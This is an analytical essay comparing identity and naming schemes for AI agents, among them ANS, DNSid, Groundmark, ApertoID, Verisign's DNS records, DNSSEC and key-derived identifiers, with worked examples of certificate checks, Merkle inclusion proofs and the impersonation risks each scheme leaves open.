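
Trust on first use works better for a person with one laptop than for a company running many agents. Many agents run in temporary environments that the company creates for one job and then deletes, so every run is a first use unless the company stores the pinned keys centrally and gives them to each new instance.

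### Stolen keys

The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, included drivers validly signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese technology companies. With a stolen copy of Alice's key, Mallory could sign a harmful version 1.5.0 that would pass every check in the worked example. The client would ask users for approval, but it would also report that the update came from Alice, which would make them more likely to accept it.

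Alice can make theft harder by keeping her key in a hardware device. Sigstore's short-lived keys leave little to steal, although a thief can target her GitHub account instead. Under TUF, she can require signatures from two people on separate machines. Spreading the signing over several keys also helps. In Jamshidi and colleagues' largest test, more than 80% of the signatures came from a single key, which they flagged as a risk.

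### Users who approve every prompt

ETDI relies on users to read the prompt when a tool changes. If each tool is updated once a month, someone who uses 20 servers with ten tools each would get 200 prompts a month, or almost seven a day. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that approval screens need careful design but offer no data on whether people would read them.

The closest evidence comes from *Android Permissions* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2012), which surveyed 308 Android phone users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions screen when installing an app. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Bhatt and colleagues cite this study in support of clear prompts, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that prompts will protect most people. Prompts also don't help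 when an agent works overnight and nobody is there to answer them.

A company could instead have one specialist review each update and send the approved digests to every client, and the clients would refuse anything else. For individuals, the client could ask only about changes that matter, but it is hard to decide which those are. Asking only when a tool requests new permissions or adds arguments would remove most of the prompts, but it would also let through a signed update that changed "Call after asking the user" to "Call without asking the user".

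## The case for versioned domain names, certificates and a public log

The Agent Name Service (ANS) lets a client find the right key for a publisher it has never dealt with, instead of trusting the first key it sees. Each agent's name contains a domain name and a version number, two authorities issue certificates for the agent, and a public log records every registered release.

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) makes its case with the example of a company that tells its payment agent to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The invoicing agent has a web address and a valid certificate for it, but the payment agent still has to decide whether the other agent belongs to the supplier, because an attacker could register a look-alike domain and get an equally valid certificate for that.

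The supplier could also pass a security audit and then quietly switch its agent to a different model. The address and certificate would stay the same, but the auditors would never have seen the new version.

### The name

The first release of an agent might be named `ans://v1.0.0.agent.example.com`. The `ans` is where "https" would be in a web address. The version, `v1.0.0`, always consists of three whole numbers, so a program can identify everything after the third number as the host. The host, `agent.example.com`, is the agent's domain name, which stays the same when the version changes. To reach the agent, a client drops the version and looks up the host in the DNS as usual.

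The host can have at most 237 characters. ANS adds prefixes to it to form the names of DNS records, and a full DNS name can't exceed 253 characters, which leaves 16 for the prefix. But one of the draft's optional prefixes, `_ans-identity._tls.`, has 19. This is a small error, since few publishers will pick such a long host name, but it suggests that the text needs more review.

The original proposal had a longer name. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, gave the example `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`, which has six parts:

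| Part | In the 2025 name | In the 2026 name |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | `a2a` | always `ans` |
| Agent | `textProcessor` | part of the host |
| Capability | `DocumentTranslation` | dropped |
| Provider | `AcmeCorp` | part of the host |
| Version | `v2.1` | `v1.0.0` |
| Extension | `hipaa` | dropped |

The provider was the hardest part of the name to manage. "AcmeCorp" isn't a domain name, so somebody would have had to decide which company could use it. Huang and colleagues suggested a governing authority similar to ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. When the name contains a domain, domain registration already settles who can use it. GoDaddy, the domain seller that built much of ANS, also compared the DNS with a new set of names and preferred the DNS because its servers already answer billions of queries a day and engineers already know how to use it.

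Dropping the other parts of the name, including the protocol and the extension, also helped. An agent that used both A2A and MCP would have needed two of the old names, whereas one registration can now list an address for each protocol. The extension `hipaa` looked like a claim to comply with the American law on health data, although anyone could add it. Publishers now put such claims in a separate file that refers to an auditor's report.

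GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale*, from October 2025, describes an intermediate design in which names still had six parts. Changing any part, even for a minor new version, created a new name, and the registry immediately revoked the old name's certificate. The 2026 draft instead lets publishers run old and new versions side by side for as long as they like.

### Registering an agent

Suppose the supplier holds example.com and wants to register its invoicing agent. It creates a key pair for the agent and keeps the private key. It then sends a request to a registration authority, the organisation that checks newcomers and arranges their certificates. The request contains the host, the version, a readable name, at least one address where the agent answers, and the public key.

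The registration authority checks that the supplier controls the host using ACME, the protocol through which websites already get certificates automatically. The supplier places a one-time value in a DNS record or at a set address on its website, and the authority looks for it there. The authority repeats this check at every renewal and for every new version, so a stranger who buys a lapsed domain can't simply inherit the registration.

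The supplier then receives two certificates. The server certificate, which names `agent.example.com`, is an ordinary website certificate from a public certificate authority, and the supplier can use one it already has. The identity certificate names `ans://v1.0.0.agent.example.com`, so it belongs to one version only. A private authority has to issue it because industry rules forbid public authorities from putting that kind of name in a website's certificate. Computers don't trust a private authority by default, so a client must install that authority's own certificate before it can check identity certificates. The ANS software installs it for its users.

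Next, the registration authority writes a log event containing the agent's name, the digests of both certificates and the method it used to check the domain. If the supplier sent a description of the agent, the authority also computes a digest of the description and adds it to the event. The authority signs the event and sends it to the log operator, which adds it to the log. Nobody can correct the entry after that, so a supplier that made a mistake has to register another version.

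The supplier also adds records to its DNS. In simplified form, the main ones are:

```
_ans.agent.example.com         v1.0.0, protocol, where to find the agent's card
_ans-badge.agent.example.com   v1.0.0, where to find its log entry
_443._tcp.agent.example.com    digest of the server certificate
```

In the draft's list of steps, the supplier creates these records after the log entry. GoDaddy's developer documentation gives the opposite order, which seems better because otherwise the log could show an agent as active before clients can find its records.

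### Bronze, Silver and Gold

When the payment agent connects to `agent.example.com`, it can stop at any of three levels of checking. Courtney and colleagues stress that a level describes what the client checked and isn't a grade the agent holds, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent.

At Bronze, the payment agent checks that the server certificate is valid and names the right host. A web browser does the same for every site, so Bronze needs nothing from ANS.

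At Silver, the client also computes the certificate's digest and compares it with the one in the supplier's DNS records. If a careless certificate authority gave an attacker a certificate for `agent.example.com`, the attacker would pass at Bronze but fail at Silver unless they could also change those records. The comparison counts only if the domain uses DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS answers. Without those signatures, an attacker on the network could forge the record too, so the client has to ignore it and stays at Bronze.

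At Gold, the payment agent also reads the location of the log entry from the DNS and fetches the entry. It then compares the server certificate's digest with the one in the entry, verifies a proof that the entry is in the log, and checks that the registration is still active.

Under the draft, a payment agent that can't reach the log falls back to the first two checks and records the downgrade. This is convenient when the log is down, but it also lets an attacker disable the Gold check by blocking the connection to the log. If the domain doesn't use DNSSEC either, only the browser's check remains. For a payment of $50,000, the agent would be wiser to wait until it can reach the log.

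A supplier can reduce this risk by attaching a receipt, a signed copy of the proof, to the file that describes its agent. Clients can then check the entry without contacting the log.

### A worked inclusion proof

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. The log operator arranges the digests of the entries in a Merkle tree so that it doesn't have to send the client the whole log, which would be far too slow for a check that agents might run before every payment.

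For example, suppose a log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. The operator computes the digest of each entry, joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four new digests. It pairs and hashes these to get two, then repeats the step to get one, the root. The operator signs the root together with the size of the log. This signed statement is called a checkpoint.

Suppose that the supplier's entry is number 5. The payment agent has the entry and computes its digest, $h_5$. The operator sends it three others: $h_4$, the combined digest $h_{67}$ of entries 6 and 7, and the combined digest $h_{0123}$ of the first four entries. The payment agent then computes

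$$h_{45} = H(h_4 \,\|\, h_5)$$

$$h_{4567} = H(h_{45} \,\|\, h_{67})$$

$$\text{root} = H(h_{0123} \,\|\, h_{4567})$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. The entry's number determines which value goes on the left at each step. If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 5 is in the log. Any change to the entry would alter $h_5$, and with it the root.

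The proof needs one digest for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries that fit. A log of $n$ entries therefore needs $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ digests, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a log of 1,000,000 entries,

$$2^{19} = 524{,}288 < 1{,}000{,}000 \le 1{,}048{,}576 = 2^{20}$$

so the proof has 20 digests. A SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes, so the whole proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. The digests of all the entries would come to 32 megabytes. Even a log of a billion entries would need only 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

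A similar proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the operator has only added entries between an older checkpoint and a newer one. Someone who kept last month's checkpoint can therefore detect whether the operator has since removed or rewritten the supplier's entry.

Neither proof can detect an operator that keeps two logs and shows one of them only to the payment agent. To prevent this, Courtney and colleagues propose publishing the root at intervals on a public ledger that the operator doesn't control. The payment agent would have to compare the root it received with the one on the ledger, and the Gold check doesn't include that comparison.

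### The look-alike supplier

A Gold result confirms that the payment agent has reached the registered agent at `agent.example.com`, but not that example.com belongs to the supplier. As at the MCP Registry, an attacker with a look-alike domain can pass the domain check, and the attacker's agent will then get a Gold result from every client. If the payment agent knew the supplier's real domain, say from the contract, it could reject the look-alike with the browser's check alone. The required parts of ANS therefore help less with the first half of the $50,000 problem than the example suggests.

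The supplier can optionally include its legal entity identifier, a code that identifies one company no matter which domains it uses. It can also buy a server certificate for which the authority checks the organisation as well as the domain. The payment agent could then compare the registered company with the one on the contract. It could also check the log to see how long the supplier's agent has been registered, which would help a little because an impostor's record would usually be short. Courtney and colleagues expect separate scoring services to combine such signals with audit reports and records of past transactions.

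The most useful of these parts, the legal entity identifier, is on hold for now. Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a machine-written summary that no person read before publication, reports that the current specification lists it as "Postponed". The two kinds of organisation identifier listed as active are based on a domain name or a key, and neither would let the payment agent identify the company it is dealing with.

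A payment agent that has confirmed it is dealing with the right supplier must still decide whether its company owes the money. The Agent Name Service project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, lets applications decide what another agent may do.

### The declared version and the running code

ANS helps more when a supplier changes its agent after an audit, as long as the supplier follows the rules. Any change to the agent's code or configuration requires a new version number and a new registration. If the auditors examined version 1.0.0 and the log shows that the supplier has moved to 1.1.0, the payment agent can hold the payment until someone has looked at the new version. It doesn't need to ask the supplier, whose answer might be unreliable.

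But the supplier can break the rules without failing a check. Courtney and colleagues say that their mechanisms prove which version the supplier declared and when. The registration authority never receives the code, and the log has no digest of it. In the smallest permitted registration, the log doesn't even have a digest of the agent's description. The supplier could keep the name at 1.0.0, replace the model behind it and still pass at Gold.

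The design includes monitoring services, which regularly compare an agent's DNS records and description with the log. In the draft's example, a monitor finds that somebody has changed the `_ans` record to point to a file on a malicious site. This is useful, but the target for detecting a DNS change is 24 hours, and the $50,000 may be gone by then. A monitor also can't detect which model answers the supplier's requests. Courtney and colleagues leave this gap to future work, such as hardware that measures the code it is running and signs the result.

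The log can still help afterwards. If the supplier swapped the model in March and someone discovered the fraud in June, the log would show that the supplier had declared no new version in between. An auditor or a court could hold that omission against the supplier.

Honest suppliers can also cause a difficulty, because they may run two versions at once while their customers move to the new one. When the payment agent connects to `agent.example.com`, it receives the same server certificate for either version. Both log entries contain that certificate's digest, so both match. The match shows that the payment agent has reached one of the registered versions, but apparently not which one. This could matter a good deal if the audit covered only one of them.

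The check works better when the invoicing agent makes the call. That agent then presents its identity certificate, which names a single version, and the payment agent can look up the matching log entry.

### If the authority and the log operator work together

The draft assigns the domain check to one organisation and the record-keeping to another so that each limits what the other can do. A dishonest log operator can't invent a registration, because it can't produce the registration authority's signature. A dishonest registration authority can sign a false registration, but the log entry is public. The entry also identifies the server that processed it, so auditors can find everything else that server processed.

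Courtney and colleagues admit that this protection fails if the two work together. They could register an agent under the supplier's domain without asking the supplier. If the registration authority also controlled the private certificate authority, which the draft allows, they could issue a matching identity certificate. An attacker's agent could then present the false certificate to the payment agent and ask for the $50,000.

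No conspiracy may be necessary. The draft allows one organisation to run both services, and then a single break-in might be enough.

Their main remedy is again the public log. It would record when the false entry appeared and make the entry hard to remove, but the supplier would still have to watch the log for registrations under its own domain.

The supplier's own DNS offers better protection, because the supplier can publish the digest of its real identity certificate there. The draft says the registration authority must not have permission to change that kind of record. If the domain uses DNSSEC, a payment agent that checked the record would find that the false certificate didn't match. But the record is optional, and the Silver check covers only the server certificate.

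### A new registration for every change

The versioning rule also makes work for publishers. A developer who fixes one line of code has to create a new key pair, request a certificate, wait for the domain check, install the certificate and update the DNS. The ANS software reduces this to a single command. The draft sets a target of under two minutes for the registration authority's part in the typical case.

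Going back to an earlier release is awkward. If version 1.0.1 has a bug and the publisher wants to return to 1.0.0, it has to register the old code again as 1.0.2 and revoke 1.0.1, so the same code ends up with two version numbers. According to Le Fil IA, the current specification never lets a publisher reuse a number, so each number has only one registration. The benefit is that a publisher can't openly register two different descriptions as version 1.0.0.

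The volume of registrations could also become a problem. The draft sets a target of 1,000 registrations an hour for a registration authority, or 24,000 a day. If 100,000 agents each changed one setting a day, they would need more than four times that. Developers often adjust an agent's instructions several times in an afternoon, and it seems likely that many would skip registration for small changes, since nothing would fail if they did.

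### The specification since April 2026

The April text is an Internet-Draft. Its three-part name was the second attempt, made after the 2025 version expired. Courtney and colleagues submitted the draft as individuals, and no group at the internet's standards body had adopted it. They last revised it on April 13, and it was due to expire on October 15.

By then the work had moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) said in June that it intended to launch ANS as a project, and it did so on November 10. The specification now has seven documents, which cover naming, registration, DNS records, the log, monitoring and how agents check each other. The Linux Foundation called the specification "now formalized", which was premature, since the project's own website still described the documents as drafts under active development. Le Fil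 IA reports that all of them were at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0, and that a proposal to change their status to "Active" was still waiting for approval on November 19.

The newer text no longer requires publishers to use DNSSEC, and it makes both the identity certificate and the DNS record with the server certificate's digest optional. Before a client trusts another agent, it checks one certificate. The log must contain that certificate for that agent, the registration must still be valid, and the agent must prove that it holds the private key. The client can do this online, or offline with a signed receipt and a short-lived token that gives the registration's status. A revoked agent can keep passing the offline check for up to about two hours.

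Publishers will find these rules easier to meet, and many domains don't use DNSSEC anyway. But an agent without an identity certificate has nothing of its own that identifies its version, so a client would have to rely on the DNS and the log. When two versions share a server certificate, the client would face the same uncertainty in both directions.

### Use so far

Publishers can already register agents with a working service, so use of ANS has gone beyond sample code. GoDaddy (2025) opened its ANS interface to outside developers in November 2025, a month after it presented the project. The interface has separate addresses for testing and for real registrations, and GoDaddy handles the domain check automatically for domains it manages. GoDaddy also runs a public search page where people can find agents by name, protocol or capability and see whether they are verified.

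The reference code, which includes a registration authority, a log and a program for offline checks, drew little interest at first. In June 2026, Ecosyste.ms recorded two stars (bookmarks by other users) and two forks (copies for further work). These counts are weak evidence about demand, because they date from before the Linux Foundation launch and companies that use GoDaddy's service don't need the code.

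At the launch, the Linux Foundation listed 11 supporting organisations and pointed to two tools that use ANS identities. The agent directory of AGNTCY, another Linux Foundation project, can now verify those identities. ANS Finder searches for agents and passes the tests of a separate standard for agent search. Both tools help people find agents, but the protection in the $50,000 example would require payment agents to reject suppliers that fail the checks. A directory listing doesn't show that any payment agents do this.

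The closest match to that example is a guide from Dynamic, a company that sells software for cryptocurrency wallets. It shows developers how to give an agent a wallet and an ANS name. The recipient looks up the name, checks the agent's certificate against the log and only then accepts the wallet's signature on a payment. The guide shows that developers can combine the two systems, but it doesn't show whether anyone yet makes payments this way.

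## The case for a lasting ownership record in the DNS

Suppose an agent signs a financial report in March, and an auditor finds a serious mistake in it in September, after the company has retired the agent. The auditor needs to know which organisation was responsible for the agent in March, but doesn't need to connect to it or learn which release is current. Supporters of a lasting ownership record think an agent's identifier should mainly establish this responsibility, and that the DNS can provide the information.

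*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that existing credentials don't last long enough. Certificates expire, DNS records show only the current state of a domain, and the platform that ran the agent may not keep its records. DNSid therefore gives each agent a domain name, links it to its owner's domain and keeps the history in a log. Identity Digital, a company that operates internet domains, submitted the first draft in April 2026 and revised it in June.

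Like the builders of ANS, Ihsanullah prefers the DNS to a new naming system because it is already used everywhere. Domain holders also have contracts with registrars, and there are established procedures for disputes over names.

### The DNSid record

Suppose that the holder of example.com calls its reporting agent `reports.example.com`. It publishes one text record at `_dnsid.reports.example.com`, with these required fields:

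```
v=DNSid1
gi=example.com
ek=https://example.com/dnsid/owner-keys.json
ku=https://reports.example.com/dnsid/agent-keys.json
lr=scitt:https://log.example.net/entries/3f9a
su=https://example.com/dnsid/status
sg=kX3v...Qw8
```

The `gi` field names the owner's domain. DNSid calls the owner the accountable entity, meaning the party that registered the agent, answers for its behaviour and can revoke it. The `ek` field shows where to fetch the owner's public key, and `ku` shows where to fetch the agent's. The `lr` field points to the agent's entry in the log, and `su` points to a page showing whether the agent is active, retired or revoked. The owner signs all the other fields and puts the signature in `sg`. Optional fields can set a maximum age for the agent's key or link to its Agent Card.

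The owner and the agent must use different keys. If a thief stole the agent's key, they could impersonate the agent, but they couldn't alter the record or stop the owner from revoking the agent. Stealing only the owner's key would let them forge the record but not answer as the agent.

The agent's name can be under a different domain from its owner's. In one of the draft's examples, the agent `payroll.contractor.example` works for `acme-corp.example`. Acme has to sign the record, so the contractor can't claim Acme's backing without Acme's consent. The agent also has to sign the first log entry, which prevents Acme from claiming somebody else's agent.

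The record still names only a domain. To learn which person or company holds it, the auditor may have to ask the registrar or go to court. Ihsanullah presents this as a privacy feature, because an agent can work under a name that doesn't reveal its owner to everyone. But it also makes identifying the owner slower, and the accuracy of the result depends on how carefully the registrar checked its customer.

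### What the auditor finds in the log

By September, the log for the reporting agent might contain three events:

```
10 January   ISSUANCE       signed by the owner and the agent
2 April      KEY_ROTATION   signed with the agent's old key
30 May       RETIREMENT     signed by the owner
```

The issuance event contains both public keys, or a lasting reference to them, so the auditor doesn't depend on what example.com's website shows now. The auditor checks both signatures on this event and then uses the agent's January key to check the report, since the company didn't replace that key until April. The retirement is no reason to doubt the agent's earlier work. If the owner had instead revoked the agent because of a stolen key, the auditor would have to treat anything signed around the time of the theft as suspect.

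The auditor still has three problems. DNSid doesn't yet define how an agent should sign a report, although signed reports are a large part of the case for it. The log shows when the key was valid but not when the agent signed. A thief who obtained the January key in June could sign a false report and date it March, so the auditor needs separate evidence of the date. Finally, the link to the log is in the DNS, where a later holder of the domain could remove it, so anyone who may need the history should save the link when they receive the report.

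### Checking an agent that is still running

A customer who wants to deal with the agent now has more to check:

1. Fetch the DNS record, and reject it if there is more than one or if a required field is missing.
2. Fetch the owner's key and check the owner's signature on the record.
3. Connect to the agent at its domain name and check its website certificate.
4. Fetch the issuance event and check both signatures. The names must match the record, and the owner's key must match the current one.
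5. Trace the agent's current key back to the one in the issuance event, through any key rotations.
6. Ask the status page whether the agent is active.

If the status page is down, the customer can't report the agent as verified. This rule is stricter than the April draft of ANS, under which a client that couldn't reach the log fell back to weaker checks. But a full check needs the DNS record, two keys, the log and the status page, and a failure in any of them can stop a new transaction.

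DNSid leaves it to other systems to find agents, decide what they may do and watch how they behave. It also doesn't assess whether an agent's owner is honest.

### Where DNSid is unfinished

An agent keeps its history when it changes its own key, but loses it when its owner changes keys. Step 4 fails if the owner's current key differs from the one in the issuance event, and Ihsanullah defers a method for carrying the history across to a later document. After replacing a stolen signing key, an owner with 500 agents would therefore have to issue 500 new identities, each with an empty history. An agent sold to another company would also need a new identity and lose its history. This is the most important gap in a scheme meant to provide a lasting record of ownership.

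The draft lists the properties that a log must have but doesn't define a log format. Two companies can agree on a format privately, but until one is published, software from anyone outside that agreement can't be expected to read the log, which it needs to complete steps 4 and 5.

DNSid also has no field for the agent's software version. The `v` field gives the version of the record format, and no core log event marks a new release. An Agent Card lists a version, but the owner's signature covers only the link to the card, not its contents. If example.com had replaced the model behind its reporting agent in February, the auditor would have found the same owner, key and history. Later documents can add new kinds of event, and Ihsanullah intends DNSid to work alongside ANS, which records versions.

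### Groundmark, ApertoID and Verisign's records

DNSid identifies an owner without checking who they are, and Groundmark adds an optional check by a third party. *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that orders three items from a supplier. The operator publishes the agent's public key in a DNS text record, much as mail systems do to verify email. The agent signs the order together with the supplier's address and the time. The supplier then fetches the key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the quantity or sent a copy of the order to another supplier.

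A valid signature shows only that the order came from someone who controls the domain. A supplier that wants to know more about the operator can follow a second DNS record to a signed statement from an identity service, which must disclose how it checked the operator. In an example in *Groundmark Attestation Framework and Identity Service Provider Profile* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026), the service found the company in Ontario's business register and sent an email to its domain.

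Groundmark has four levels. Level 0 needs no statement. At level 1, a service has confirmed that a real operator controls the agent and has accepted responsibility for it. A level 2 statement confirms one fact, such as a professional licence, and a level 3 statement meets a named legal standard.

The disclosure lets a supplier accept a simple register check for a small order and ask for more before a large one. But anyone can set up an identity service, so an impostor could vouch for itself, and the supplier has to decide which services to trust. Groundmark also has no log, so once an operator removes an old key from the DNS, an auditor can't check old signatures unless somebody kept a copy of the key.

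ApertoID is better suited than DNSid to dealing with agents that falsely claim to act for a company. In *ApertoID* (Ferro, 2026), a domain holder publishes one record for each authorised agent, with its web address and usually a public key. A separate policy record specifies whether others should reject, flag or ignore agents that claim to represent the domain but fail the check. DNSid has no equivalent, since the absence of a DNSid record means only that nobody has published one.

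A company can also authorise another company's agent by pointing to the other company's record. By itself, the main ApertoID document shows only that the domain holder authorised a web address. To prove that it sent a request, the agent has to sign the request under a companion document.

ApertoID keys must have an expiry date, which Ferro recommends setting no more than 90 days ahead. This limits how long a stolen key can be used, but somebody has to keep the records current. Such dates easily go stale. Every example key in the August 2026 draft had expired in 2025, though this does no harm in a document.

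Verisign's proposal, *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026), defines two new types of DNS record for finding agents. An AIDISCA record lists an agent's protocol, abilities, web address and certificate data. An AIINDEX record lists the agents that a domain holder wants others to find. A client gets everything it needs to connect from one AIDISCA record, so an outage at one of several services can't leave it with only part of the information. However, DNS software and hosting companies would have to support the new types, whereas the other three proposals use ordinary text records.

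| Proposal | Stored in the DNS | Who vouches for the operator | Software version named? | Log? | DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNSid | Owner's domain, links to keys, log and status, owner's signature | The owner, through its own signature | No | Yes, format not yet defined | Recommended |
| Groundmark | Agent's key, links to statements about the operator | An identity service, if the operator uses one | No | No | Required |
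| ApertoID | Policy, agent's address, key and expiry date | The domain holder | No | No | Recommended |
| Verisign's records | Protocol, abilities, address, certificate data, list of agents | Nobody beyond the domain holder | No | No | Required |

### Whether the version belongs in the name

None of these four proposals puts the agent's version in its name, and there is a good reason not to. A name is useful because other people write it down. A customer may have the agent's name in a contract, a list of approved suppliers, a payment limit and an audit file, and all of these would need updating if the name changed with every release. Most customers would probably give up and approve every version in advance, which would defeat the purpose of including the version. Responsibility doesn't change with a release either, since the owner of example.com is as responsible for version 1.0.1 as for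 1.0.0.

*DNS-Native AI Agent Naming and Resolution* (Cui, 2026) describes a way to publish an agent's version without putting it in the name. An agent called `translator.example.com` keeps that name through every release, and DNS records for that name show where versions 3 and 2 are running. A client gets version 3 unless it asks for version 2.

Courtney and colleagues include the version so that a customer that approved only an audited 1.0.0 has a reason to review 1.1.0. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* says that agents that carry out important transactions must make their version clear, although websites don't have to.

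ANS also addresses part of the objection. The domain in the name stays the same across versions, so a scoring service can combine their records. Each new version's log entry also refers to the version it replaced.

The two sides are therefore closer than their names suggest. ANS protects the customer mainly through the signed log entry for each release, which a scheme with unversioned names could also have. Cui's version labels are weaker because they are in DNS records that the publisher can edit. It seems right to leave the version out of an ownership record as long as a signed history of releases exists somewhere else, but DNSid doesn't provide such a history.

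### How much depends on DNSSEC

DNSSEC signatures form a chain. The DNS root's key authenticates the key of ".com", which authenticates the key of "example.com", which signs the domain's own records. This protects a client only if the domain holder has signed the domain and if the client's resolver, the service that looks up names for it, checks the chain.

Often the domain is unsigned, the user's resolver doesn't check signatures, or both. By rough estimates from the mid-2020s, only about one in 20 .com domains was signed, and about a third of internet users had resolvers that checked signatures. Signing is much more common under some country domains. More than half of the Netherlands' .nl domains were signed, after its registry offered registrars a discount for signing them.

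These low figures don't rule out Groundmark or Verisign's records, both of which require DNSSEC. Noss and Jeftovic reasonably argue that the requirement falls only on those who choose to take part. A company that wants to publish an agent can sign its domain, and a customer can run a resolver that checks signatures. But the figures do suggest that many companies would have to start using DNSSEC, which they have so far avoided.

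Companies may have good reasons not to sign their domains with DNSSEC. A mistake in the signatures can make a domain, including the company's website and email, unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. To limit the risk, a company would need a separate domain for its agents. Signing only `agents.example.com` wouldn't help, because the chain from the root has to pass through `example.com`.

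DNSid can work without DNSSEC, but with less assurance. Suppose Mallory can forge the DNS answers that a customer receives about `reports.example.com`. Mallory could send a record that names `mallory.example` as the owner, with a valid signature from Mallory's own key. A customer who checked only that signature would accept the wrong owner, but also checking the issuance event would reveal the forgery, because Mallory couldn't produce the agent's signature without its private key. That check needs the log, which has no common format yet.

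### Who is making the proposals

Several of these proposals come from companies that sell domain services. According to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, Identity Digital says it operates more than 34 million domains. Verisign runs the .com registry, and GoDaddy, which helped build ANS, sells domains to the public. Noss used to head Tucows, another domain company, and Jeftovic works at easyDNS.

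These companies know the DNS well, but they would also gain if every agent needed a name in it. This interest is clearest in DNSid. Ihsanullah writes that its accountability and privacy properties are strongest when each agent has a separately registered domain. If each registration cost $10 a year, a company with 1,000 agents would then pay $10,000 a year. But the draft also allows names such as `reports.example.com`, which need no new registration, and most companies would probably choose those.

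The designs could be sound despite the commercial interest behind them. Cui, who works at Tsinghua University, also chose domain names, and Thakar's *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery* reports that Verisign has offered a royalty-free licence for its record types. But little test evidence supports the designs. Seethiraju and colleagues measured their records and found that they would usually fit in a normal DNS reply. The DNSid and ApertoID drafts and Groundmark's core document report no tests.

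## The case for identifiers derived from keys and content

Alice keeps the name `io.github.alice` only as long as GitHub lets her keep her account, and the holder of example.com keeps that domain only by paying a registrar and following its rules. If either company suspended an account by mistake, the name could stop working for everyone who relied on it. Supporters of identifiers derived from keys and content think no company or registry should be able to grant or take away an agent's name. They want Alice to be able to make a name herself for free and prove to anyone that it is hers.

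Such names also suit short-lived agents. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop that runs thousands of shopping assistants that might each exist for only a few minutes. A program can create a key pair for each one in well under a second, without involving a registrar.

### A name computed from a public key

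Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, compute an agent's name from its public key $P$:

$$\text{name} = \text{context} \,\|\, \text{base32}(\text{RIPEMD-160}(\text{SHA-256}(P)))$$

The two hash functions reduce the key to 160 bits, and base32 writes those bits as 32 letters and digits. The context is a short code for the type of key. With a context of 1, the name might be:

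```
1exq5yqbl6l48pf0fu7juhltjkrbu2rxf
```

Suppose the name of Alice's agent is computed from its public key. A client can get the key from anyone, even Mallory, because it can recompute the name and check that it matches. It then sends the agent a random number to sign and checks the signature. Mallory can copy the name and the public key, but can't sign without the private key. If Mallory offers a different public key, the computed name won't match. Finding a second key that gives the same name would take about $2^{160}$ attempts. Engineers call such names self-certifying.

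Users therefore don't have to trust whoever stores the public key to give them the right one. But this protection doesn't cover everything stored beside the key. In one of Duda and colleagues' examples, a DNS record also lists the agent's protocol and what the agent does, and the agent's key doesn't sign those details. An attacker who forged the record could change them without changing the key, so their protection depends on DNSSEC.

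Alice can update her agent's software as often as she likes without changing the agent's name. Changing the key is harder, because a new key gives a new name. Duda and colleagues recommend that software support key changes, but they don't explain how an agent could keep a name computed from its old key.

### A name computed from content

The InterPlanetary File System (IPFS) is a file-sharing network that names each file by a digest of its contents. If Alice publishes version 1.4.0 of her weather tool there, its name might begin with `/ipfs/wxdmyaqr`. A client can download the file from any computer that has a copy, then check that its digest matches the name. The name doesn't depend on Alice's key, so it stays the same if she changes her key.

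A name derived from a file's content changes with a software update, because version 1.5.0 has different bytes. This rules out silent changes to the file, but Alice also can't fix a bug without giving her users a new name. The name doesn't identify her as the publisher either, since anyone who uploads the same file in the same way gets the same name. Nobody can take the name away, but the file becomes unavailable if nobody keeps a copy.

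IPFS has a companion naming system, IPNS, that combines both methods. Alice gets a name computed from her key and signs a record that links it to the current file:

```
name        /ipns/bafzbeia...
value       /ipfs/wxdmyaqr...
sequence    42
expiry      1 July 2026
signature   6ed7...
```

When Alice releases version 1.5.0, she signs a new record with the new file's name and sequence number 43. A client that has seen record 43 can refuse record 42. The IPNS name stays the same after the update, but Alice would need a new one if she changed her key.

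### Decentralized identifiers

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name that leads to a document listing the keys that are valid now. In `did:example:agent123`, the middle part names the method, which is a set of rules for creating the identifier, looking it up and changing its document. In simplified form, the document might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "did:example:agent123",
  "verificationMethod": [{
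    "id": "did:example:agent123#key-1",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mk...9fQ2"
  }],
  "service": [{
    "type": "A2A",
    "serviceEndpoint": "https://agent.example.com"
  }]
}
```

The owner changes the key by replacing `key-1` in the document and keeps the same name. Huang and colleagues also put a digest of the agent's model and its software version in the document or in a signed statement attached to it, so software updates don't change the name either. They give a new DID to every copy of an agent and to every run of a short-lived agent.

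How independent a DID is depends on its method. Only some methods create the DID from a public key, although Ramil and colleagues describe DIDs that way. A `did:key` name contains the key itself, so changing the key changes the name. A `did:web` name points to a document on a website, so a registrar can take the name away by revoking the domain. A `did:ethr` name is based on an account on the Ethereum blockchain, which also records later key changes. No registrar is involved, but each change costs a fee.

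| Construction | After a key change | After a software update | Who could take the name away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name from a key | New name | Same name | Nobody |
| Name from content | Same name | New name | Nobody |
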